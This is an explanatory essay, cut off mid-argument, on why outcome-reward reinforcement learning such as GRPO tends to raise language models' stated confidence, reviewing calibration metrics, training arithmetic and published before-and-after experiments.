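# Why outcome-reward reinforcement learning erodes a model's expressed uncertainty

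## Expressed uncertainty, calibration and outcome-reward training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by checking its final answers. The model writes out a solution to a problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes responses that pass more likely and those that fail less likely. The score, called an outcome reward, applies to the whole response but depends only on whether the final answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that this method raised a model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But models trained this way also tend to become more confident, including when they are wrong, and researchers disagree about the cause and about how much it matters.

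A model asked how many prime numbers lie between 100 and 150 might respond "10", which is correct, "10, but I'm only about 60% sure", or "I don't know". An outcome reward gives the first two responses 1 and the third 0. If the model had answered 9, with or without the hedge, it would have got 0, the same as for the refusal. In DeepSeek's set-up, the model must put its final answer in a fixed format, for example inside a box, and a program reads the box, so a hedge outside it has no effect on the mark for accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern, in which a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer and an abstention gets the same reward as an error.

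Confident guessing is easy to find in commercial models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report three models' answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT gave a term from statistics, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a group-buying scheme, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT added that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but this falls short of expressing doubt about its own answer. These models went through many kinds of training, so the example illustrates confident guessing but doesn't show that outcome rewards caused it.

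### Three places where uncertainty shows

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. **Token confidence** is confidence calculated from the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole string, but that product shrinks as the string gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71.

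**Agreement among repeated samples** can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. One asks the model the same question ten times, with random sampling switched on, and counts how many responses end in the same answer. If seven do, agreement is 70%. Free-text answers have to be counted by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two responses in the same cluster when each implies the other, then measure how widely the responses spread over the clusters.

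**Stated confidence** is the certainty expressed in the model's output, either as a number ("60%") or in words ("probably", "I'm certain"). It is the only one of these signals that most users see. Because it is generated text, its tokens have their own probabilities, and a model can write "about 60% sure" with a token confidence of 0.99.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers that carry a confidence of 0.6, 60% should be correct, and likewise for every other value:

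P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Few answers share exactly the same score, so in practice researchers sort the answers into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, where each bin counts in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

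Positive calibration error (PCE) is the same sum over only those bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It counts overconfidence and ignores underconfidence.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, while 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

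The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over answers, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the true probability. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

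The second term is out of the forecaster's hands, and the first is zero only at q = p.

ECE and AUROC can rank two models in opposite orders even when the models give the same answers. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and both get the same six right. Model A states 60% confidence in every answer. Model B states 95% confidence in its six correct answers and 85% in its four wrong ones.

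| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.37 |
| PCE | 0 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reader decide which answers to double-check. Although Model B is badly overconfident, a reader who knows its scoring pattern can pick out all four errors. Model B is also easier to repair. Changing its 95% scores to 100% and its 85% scores to 0% would fix it completely, whereas no such rule can separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones. Isotonic regression, a standard repair method, fits a curve that adjusts the scores without reversing their order. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) found that this method often worked with as few as 50 graded examples, though a curve fitted on one dataset or model did not always carry over to another.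 A claim that training "damages calibration" can therefore mean either that the scores are inflated or that their ranking no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. This makes it harder to use ECE to track a model through training. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.45 when half its answers are right and 0.15 when 80% are, even though the way it expresses doubt hasn't changed. The paper also reports PCE to isolate overconfidence, but in this example PCE falls by the same amount.

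### Why the three signals disagree

Token confidence depends on which tokens are measured. After a model writes out a faulty derivation, it may assign the resulting wrong answer a probability close to 1. Ma, Schell and colleagues compared scores from the final answer alone with scores from the full response, including the reasoning, for five models on school-level word problems. The full-response scores had lower ECE for every combination of model and dataset, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Damani and colleagues had the same problem when they used the probability of the answer tokens as a baseline, because the model usually states an answer during its reasoning, which inflates that probability.

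A model's token confidence in an answer also depends on the prompt before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt, across five models and four datasets. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. The AUROC of token confidence also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. On average, stated confidence was therefore the better guide after the bare question, but token confidence was better after the original prompt. Any general claim that one signal is better than another needs the caveat that the result can depend on the prompt.

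Measuring agreement among samples avoids the problem of wording. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, their measure predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a measure that ignored meaning. It detects arbitrary answers, such as when a model names one target for a cancer drug on one attempt and a different target on the next. It doesn't detect a common misconception that the model has learned and repeats every time, because the samples all agree.

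Stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence on a scale of verbal labels. Later the models saw their own answers again and had to either commit to them or withdraw with "I don't know". The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token confidence. But they predicted the decision to commit better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC, while the same difference for token confidence was about 0.02. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to stand by an answer, and found the same pattern in four reasoning models.

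Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted linear probes (simple statistical readouts) to the internal activations of three small open models. One direction in the activations tracked how often the model got a question right, another tracked the confidence it stated, and the two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. So a model can carry usable information about its own accuracy but make little use of it when stating its confidence. Stated confidence may still be more than wording. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a representation of confidence forms while the model is generating the answer, before any request for a rating, and that it carries information beyond the token probabilities. The two papers' results are compatible if this representation is something like Kumaran's readiness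 to commit.

Outcome rewards cannot be the whole reason for these disagreements. Miao and Ungar found the perpendicular directions in a base model, which had gone through no reinforcement learning, so the effect of RLVR comes on top of a mismatch that already existed.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The most common algorithm in research on RLVR and confidence is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One step of GRPO works as follows.

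The current policy produces a group of responses to the same question, and a program scores each response. In the simplest case, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 responses, per step. It added a reward for using the required format to the reward for a correct answer.

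The algorithm next turns rewards into advantages. An advantage is how much better a response did than expected, and in GRPO the expectation comes from the rest of the group. (Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, an older algorithm, trains a separate model to predict the reward.) For response i with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

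In a group of 8 responses of which 2 are right, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero. *DARO* (2025) derives the general formula. With k right responses out of K, the advantages are √((K − k)/k) for the right ones and −√(k/(K − k)) for the wrong ones. A rare success therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. With 6 right out of 8, for example, the advantages are +0.58 for right responses and −1.73 for wrong ones. When all or none of the responses are right, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the reward then provides no gradient from that question.

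Finally, the update raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sums up the result as the model becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, including those that express doubt. If one of the two correct responses contains the words "I'm only about 60% sure", those words get an advantage of +1.73. In a wrong response the same words get −0.58, even though doubt was appropriate there.

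Clipping is one of two devices that limit how far the policy moves, and it works within a single batch of samples. It compares a token's new probability with its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Once the ratio passes a set limit in the direction of the update, the token stops contributing to the update. With a limit of 0.2, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 is not pushed further up once it is above 0.12, or further down once it is below 0.08.

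The KL penalty discourages drift over the whole run. It grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of the reference model, a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over responses that the policy produces. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight. DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Damani and colleagues left the penalty out.

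Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. In natural-log units, it is 0.69 for a choice between two tokens at 50% each, 0.06 at 99% against 1%, and zero for a deterministic policy. A fast fall toward zero during training is called entropy collapse. Low entropy alone does not show overconfidence, because a policy that gives the same correct answer every time also has low entropy, and its high confidence is justified. Low entropy, high stated confidence and confidence that no longer tracks correctness are separate properties, so an experiment that measures one does not measure the others.

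### Four explanations and a sceptical reading

Proposed explanations differ on which part of this training step erodes expressed uncertainty. One is that the reward gives no credit for admitting doubt and so favours confident guessing. Damani and colleagues argue this for training, and Kalai and colleagues for the benchmarks developers use to select models. A second explanation is maximization itself. Ma, Wen and colleagues give a proof meant to show that a policy that maximizes expected correctness, with nothing to maintain its entropy, eventually puts all its probability on a single response. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, attribute the problem to the advantage estimates, particularly GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they argue introduces bias. The last explanation is that training reinforces whatever scored well in a finite, noisy sample. Some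 of those high scores were luck, so the options it selects tend to look better than they are. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

A sceptic could argue that little has been lost. A model that has become more accurate should be more confident, and if its scores still rank right answers above wrong ones, as Model B's do, the overconfidence can be corrected by rescaling the scores with a modest amount of graded data.

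## What happens to confidence when models are trained on outcomes

Critics and defenders of outcome rewards agree that a model's confidence rises during training. They disagree about whether it rises more than accuracy, and whether it still separates right answers from wrong ones afterwards. Settling this requires measuring the same model in the same way before and after training, and few experiments have that design.

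### Stated confidence before and after

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two different paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question. They included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest, so a model that judged its evidence well had good reason to vary its confidence. They asked the model to state its confidence only when they tested it, not during training, and asked the base model to do the same in its test.

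Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, which suggests better calibration, but AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance. The researchers also tested both models on six datasets not used in training, covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science. On these, accuracy barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%), ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, and AUROC again fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

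These scores allow a rough estimate of the trained model's stated confidence. If a model gives the same confidence c to every answer and is right a fraction a of the time, its ECE is |c − a| and its Brier score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). With a = 0.63 and c = 1, both come to 0.37, matching the values Damani and colleagues report. On the unfamiliar datasets, the same calculation gives 0.46 for both, which also matches. The trained model's scores are therefore those of a model that writes "100%" after every answer, while the base model's scores fit a constant of about 93%. Training seems to have raised confidence by around 7 points everywhere, but it raised accuracy by 23 points on HotpotQA and by less than one point elsewhere.

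A second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, gave similar results. On three maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9%, ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26, and AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47. On five datasets outside mathematics, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, but ECE also rose, from 0.45 to 0.49.

However, the base model's confidence was already a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. Its AUROC was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, so these runs removed only a weak signal.

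Ma, Wen and colleagues used a model whose stated confidence was slightly more informative at the start. They took Qwen3-8B, a later Alibaba model, ran it in the mode that skips long reasoning, and trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. Its stated confidence became less useful for picking out errors, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532 on average across five maths benchmarks and declining on each one. Yet the usual measures of overconfidence improved over the same run, with ECE falling from 0.435 to 0.372 and PCE from 0.426 to 0.363.

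### Token confidence and internal signals

The same model's token confidence rose from an average of about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. PCE based on token confidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across the five benchmarks. Ma, Wen and colleagues present this increase as evidence that training amplifies overconfidence.

The reported effect is plausible in direction but doubtful in size. They report an ECE of 0.248 for the trained model alongside that PCE of 0.362, but PCE cannot exceed ECE because it adds up only some of the same gaps. ECE also cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The trained model got 42.5% of the 2024 AIME questions right, so an average confidence of 0.98 implies an ECE of at least 0.55, but the reported figure is 0.370. The averages and the calibration scores may come from different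 questions or different ways of computing confidence.

AUROC doesn't depend on bins, so it avoids at least some of these problems. For token confidence, it fell by between 0.014 and 0.066 on four of the five maths benchmarks and rose slightly on the other, which left it at about 0.75. When the researchers trained the same model on programming problems instead, AUROC rose on all three code benchmarks, from 0.659 to 0.788 on one of them. So outcome training doesn't always make confidence less informative.

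In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used probes, in this case small neural networks, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right, instead of measuring its words or token probabilities. They fitted one probe to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to write long reasoning, and another to the same model after GRPO training on mathematics.

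On five maths benchmarks, the probe's ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.130 after training. PCE, which measures overconfidence, stayed flat (0.066 before and 0.065 after), so the extra error was mostly underconfidence. Much of it came from MATH-500, a fairly easy benchmark on which the trained model got 89% right but the probe predicted a lower accuracy. Overconfidence grew on the hardest questions, with PCE rising from 0.155 to 0.195 on AIME 2025. Outside mathematics, the probe's calibration improved a good deal, with ECE falling from 0.182 to 0.130 on programming, from 0.336 to 0.154 on logic and from 0.263 to 0.054 on graduate-level science.

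The result suggests that outcome training leaves information about correctness in the model's activations. Researchers can measure that information with a probe, but users never see the probe's score. The model's wording, which users do see, changed with training. Wang and colleagues found that on AIME 2025 the GRPO-trained model used markedly fewer phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" per token than the original.

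The table below collects the main results. The last row averages the programming, logic and science tests.

| Model and signal | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence | HotpotQA (trained on) | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Same model | six unfamiliar datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence | mathematics (trained on) | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
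| Same model | five unfamiliar datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | mathematics (trained on) | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B, probe | mathematics (trained on) | 54.3% → 62.1% | 0.101 → 0.130 | not reported |
| Same model | three unfamiliar datasets | 36.1% → 41.0% | 0.260 → 0.113 | not reported |

### The case that little is lost

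A defender of outcome training can accept all of these numbers. In the HotpotQA experiment, someone who believed every answer would have been wrong about 60% of the time with the base model and 37% of the time with the trained model. If a model is going to sound sure of itself anyway, it is better for it to be right more often. A more careful user can ignore the stated confidence and use token probabilities or a probe, which still carry a usable signal after training.

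Outcome training may improve a model's judgement of itself by teaching it to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same four 32-billion-parameter backbones. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, reasoned about how sure it was, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure.

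Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its ordinary counterpart got 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' chains of thought. They cut each chain off at the start, after 10% of its length, after 20% and so on, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved as the chain went on, while their accuracy stayed fairly stable. The ordinary models' calibration did not consistently improve, and for some it got worse.

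They also edited the chains from one of the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen. When they removed the detours and backtracking and kept only the steps that supported the final answer, ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. When they removed only the hedging phrases, such as "I think" and "maybe", ECE rose to 0.109, but AUROC also rose, to 0.837, because the model now stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time and usually gave its correct answers 95%.

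Ordinary models could also reason in this slower style without any training. With three examples of it in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. This supports the view that the benefit comes from considering alternatives. Longer reasoning alone seems not to be enough, since forcing the reasoning models to continue after they had finished brought no reliable gain.

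The count of 33 out of 36 is weaker evidence about outcome rewards than it seems, because the paired models don't differ only in outcome training. R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, with no outcome rewards of its own. Qwen3 is a single model with an optional thinking mode, so comparing its two modes shows the effect of thinking with training held constant. The tables also appear to contain an error, since two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical scores to three decimal places on every dataset. If one of those rows was copied by mistake, the count becomes 27 out of 30, which is still a large majority.

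One pair of models in the results comes close to the right comparison. The Chinese developer Skywork made OR1-Preview by training R1-Distill-Qwen further with automatically checked rewards, mainly on mathematics and code. Yoon and colleagues tested both models but didn't compare them for this purpose. On the two sets of factual questions, ECE was slightly worse after the extra training (0.042 to 0.052, and 0.195 to 0.219), while AUROC was slightly better. On the four multiple-choice sets, AUROC fell for both of the mathematical ones (0.677 to 0.647, and 0.842 to 0.824) and rose for the other two. With 1,000 questions per set, changes this small could be noise. This is probably the best evidence for a sceptic, because the stated confidence of a larger model that reasons at length remained roughly as informative after outcome training as before.

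Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that a model answered wrongly at every level of reasoning effort. Because every answer in this set is wrong, ECE equals the model's average confidence. From the lowest effort to the highest, it rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Anthropic's Claude. This doesn't directly contradict Yoon and colleagues, because confidence in correct answers may have grown by more. According to Damani and colleagues' summary of AbstentionBench, a test built from unanswerable questions, training for reasoning also often made models worse at declining to answer.

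The two bodies of evidence come from rather different models. On HotpotQA, the outcome-trained model of Damani and colleagues averaged only 92 tokens per response, and Ma, Wen and colleagues had switched long reasoning off. Neither experiment gave the model much room to explore alternatives and reconsider, which seems to help. Wang and colleagues used a model that reasons at length, and their results are the most mixed of the three, but they measured confidence with a probe. An experiment that trains a long-reasoning model on outcomes alone and tracks its stated confidence throughout training would be more decisive than any of these.

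### Why AUROC and unfamiliar tasks are the cleaner tests

When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, the change in its ECE is the change in its average confidence minus the change in its accuracy. For the HotpotQA model, this is about 0.07 − 0.23 = −0.16 on the task it trained on and 0.07 − 0.01 = +0.06 on unfamiliar tasks. Confidence rose by the same amount on both, but ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On the unfamiliar tasks, accuracy barely improved, so ECE rose. A user who asks a new kind of question therefore gets answers that sound more confident than before training but are barely more accurate.

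AUROC measures how well a model's confidence scores separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, so adding 7 points to every score leaves it unchanged. Rescaling the scores afterwards, as the sceptic proposes, can't create that separation in a model that states 100% every time, because every answer would still have the same score.

But AUROC can change when accuracy does, because training changes which errors remain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 50 right with 95% confidence, 25 wrong with 60% confidence and 25 wrong with 95% confidence. Half the errors have lower confidence than the correct answers and the other half tie with them, so AUROC is 0.75. Now suppose that after training, the model answers the 25 questions it got wrong with 60% confidence correctly, with 95% confidence. All the remaining errors then have the same confidence as the correct answers, so AUROC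 falls to 0.5, even though the model hasn't become more confident in any wrong answer. This effect could account for part of the drop that Ma, Wen and colleagues measured, since accuracy on their benchmarks rose by 11 points.

The format of the questions can also distort AUROC. Yoon and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice questions, ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they chose the nearest one. Their AUROC rose because the options revealed when they had made a mistake, not because they were better at judging their own limits.

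The most reliable measure of how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is therefore AUROC on unfamiliar tasks where accuracy did not change. In the HotpotQA experiment, it fell slightly, from an already low 0.54 to 0.50. The evidence that overconfidence rises on such tasks is stronger than the evidence that discrimination falls, since the fall looks larger only where accuracy also changed.

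### Current frontier models

Developers seldom publish measurements of their models' calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report included plots showing that the model was well calibrated after pre-training and noticeably worse after post-training. That result made the problem widely known, but GPT-4's post-training relied on human preferences rather than checkable answers, and the model is long out of date. For today's models, the only measurements available were taken after all training was complete.

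Some commercial models express uncertainty well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 of them 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others were practically impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of probabilities and was, if anything, underconfident on all four types of question. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

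The same test provides some evidence that reasoning helps. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so the improvement may come from better answers rather than better self-knowledge.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit by Sánchez (2026) at the company Toryx, gave six models an easier test, reading values off charts. Most were underconfident. Anthropic's Fable 5 got 97.1% right with an average stated confidence of 89.3%. GPT-5.6-sol was equally accurate and stated 97.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% but got only 84.3% right. Sánchez then gave models finance and insurance questions whose answers were scattered through a large folder of documents. He reports that their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong,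 and that several of the audit's conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

A model's stated confidence can be much less accurate when the task is near the limit of what it can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (August 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested this with unsolved problems from geometric analysis. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures, each of which it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and state a probability for every one. They dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly worded. For the other 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). Although solving nine open conjectures is a remarkable mathematical result, the forecasts were very poor. ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50%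 for every problem.

Its AUROC, though, was 0.714. The 17 problems with the highest stated chances included four of the nine solutions, so a mathematician who followed the ranking would have saved a good deal of effort. As the sceptic describes, the stated chances were far too high but their order was informative. These results call for caution because the model picked the problems for their high estimated chances, which favours overestimates, and because with only nine successes the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1.

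Models have also become better at refusing to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of hard factual questions whose main score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the current board, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The next lowest, at 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. It probably knows little, so it presumably declines most of the questions it would have got wrong. Declining to answer is a way of expressing uncertainty, and a reward for correct answers alone does nothing to encourage it.

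We can't tell from results like these whether outcome rewards do lasting harm, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their full training recipes or release the versions of their models from just before reinforcement learning. Gemini 4's low hallucination rate may come from training that explicitly rewards refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6's good calibration may come from a separate stage that repaired damage from outcome rewards. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's overconfidence about open conjectures is just as hard to interpret. It could have arisen in pre-training, since Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was already around 93%, with most of its HotpotQA answers wrong, before it had received any outcome reward.

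## The view that the reward gives no credit for doubt

The most common explanation for overconfidence after outcome training is that the reward gives no credit for expressing doubt. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Damani and colleagues conclude that such a reward "incentivizes overconfident guessing".

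*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice on an exam with a binary grader, which scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. The test-taker knows this rule but not which responses score 1, so its uncertainty is a probability distribution over possible graders. Each possible grader gives a 1 to at least one response, so whatever the test-taker believes, at least one response has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the example of a stranger's birthday, where naming any date has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and admitting ignorance has none.

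The post also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Most users would prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead.

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues made the comparison within single models by having each of four frontier models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score under a rule that subtracts a point for each error rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that its error rate fell from 44% to 14%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change for all four.

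This argument is mainly about how developers choose between models. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit at most. Developers select data, architectures and algorithms that raise such scores. The argument applies to reinforcement learning only if the training reward also treats abstaining as no better than a wrong answer, which it often does. The maths reward in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) gives 0 to any response without a readable boxed answer. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a reward for factual questions that gives wrong, refused and empty answers the same penalty. A reward for abstaining, such as the one in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), can make abstaining score higher on average than a guess that is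 unlikely to be right.

The proof covers abstentions but not hedged answers. A hedge leaves the reward unchanged, so maximizing the reward neither encourages nor discourages hedging. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models can also signal uncertainty by hedging or leaving out details, but they limit their analysis to the decision about what to answer. The incentive argument therefore explains why models stop abstaining, but it would not explain why they stop hedging or start to state 100% confidence, if they do.

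### One bit for a whole response

One possible cause is that the reward contains little information. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe text generation as a series of decisions, one per token, in which every decision earns zero except the last, which earns the whole reward. A right-or-wrong outcome carries at most one bit of information, and only when right and wrong are equally likely. At a success rate of 2%, it carries 0.14 bits on average. GRPO spreads that signal over the whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, and gives every token the same advantage regardless of how much it contributed to the outcome.

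Many groups give no signal because their responses are all wrong or all right. If each response to a question has a 2% chance of being right, the chance that all eight responses in a group are wrong is 0.98⁸, or 85%.

| Success rate per response | All 8 wrong | All 8 right | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | about 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 43% | about 0% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
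| 90% | about 0% | 43% | 57% |
| 98% | about 0% | 85% | 15% |

Larger groups help, but at a 2% success rate, 72% of groups of 16 are still entirely wrong, as are 52% of groups of 32. So the model learns least from the hardest questions, where doubt is most appropriate. Neither a group of eight confident errors nor a group of eight refusals produces any update. If a group contains seven refusals and one lucky guess, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38.

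*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) attributes what it calls "hallucinated certainty" to this kind of reward. The paper tracked policy entropy at the tokens where the choice matters most to the answer. Entropy started at about 1.6 and fell throughout training in both right and wrong responses, but it fell faster in the wrong ones and ended lower there. The difference could also arise because the set of wrong responses changes. Training may first correct the answers on which the model wavers, leaving mostly errors that it makes consistently, which have low entropy from the start.

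### Does training punish hedges for appearing in wrong answers?

According to a popular account, training should make hedges rarer even though the reward ignores them, because models hedge more when they are likely to be wrong. Wrong responses get negative advantages, and every token in a response, including any hedge, shares its advantage.

Suppose four of the eight responses in a group are right. Right responses get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Three responses contain a hedge, and one of those is right. The hedged responses have an average advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33, while the other five, three of them right, average (3 − 2)/5 = +0.20. It looks as if the update will discourage hedging.

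But this conclusion is wrong if the model writes the hedge after its answer, because the averages leave out how unhedged responses affect hedging. When an unhedged wrong answer gets a negative advantage, the update makes the model less likely to stop after the answer and therefore more likely to add a hedge.

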